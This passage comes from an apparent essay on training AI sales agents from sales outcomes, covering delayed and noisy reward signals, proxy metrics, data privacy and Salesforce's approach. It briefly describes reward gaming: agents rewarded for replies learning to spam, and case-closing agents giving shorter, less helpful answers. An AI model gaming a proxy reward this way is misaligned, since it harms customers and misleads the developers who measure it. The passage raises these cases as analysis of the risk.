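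In a simulated office, a developer can reduce the effect of luck by having the model attempt the same task 64 times, but a real customer can receive only one first email. The developer could instead compare each result with that customer's predicted chance of buying, so that a sale to an unlikely buyer earned more credit. This helps only if past sales records predict sales well. In the accounting firm's records, whether an enquiry came from a large or a small firm explains only about 8% of the variation in who bought. Language models could play the buyers and receive any number of emails, but a model trained on them might learn to persuade only other language models.

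Waiting for renewals delays the signal. If a sale takes three months and the contract runs for a year, the developer gets the full result after 15 months. By then, the product, the prices and the model may have changed.

Replies and meetings are tempting to reward in place of sales because they come sooner and in larger numbers, but an agent rewarded for replies could learn that spam works. In Grok's campaign, some of the job seekers wrote back to tell it to stop, and those messages would count as replies. Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* gives a similar example from customer service, in which an agent rewarded for closing cases might give shorter and less helpful answers. A mixed score could subtract points for complaints, refunds and cancellations, though someone would still have to decide how heavily to weigh complaints against sales.

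As with product decisions, the training signal is much better when there are many customers, and people who buy cheap products mostly decide alone. Developers will probably train sales agents on cheap, widely bought products first. Those agents may get very good at recommending a $10 subscription without learning much about selling a contract that takes three months and involves five people.

A model developer could get around the small numbers by combining records from thousands of firms, but privacy and competition make that difficult. Sales calls contain personal details, private prices and customers' plans, and a firm may not want to help train a model that its competitors will also use. Huang and colleagues invented the company records they used, partly because there was so little public business data. Companies that supply sales software could combine records more easily, if their customers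 agree. Salesforce says its own agents handle more than 11 million calls a day.

Salesforce mostly recommends improving an agent's instructions, tools and stored knowledge while leaving the model itself unchanged. Each change is based on what happened with one firm's customers and tested in simulations before it goes live. Salesforce sells such agents and gives no results from a controlled trial of them in sales. But the method avoids some of the privacy problem, because a firm can keep what its agent has learned in-house. It would also make the sequence of stages less likely to sustain itself, since the developer would be paid for a sales agent but get little data for training the next one.
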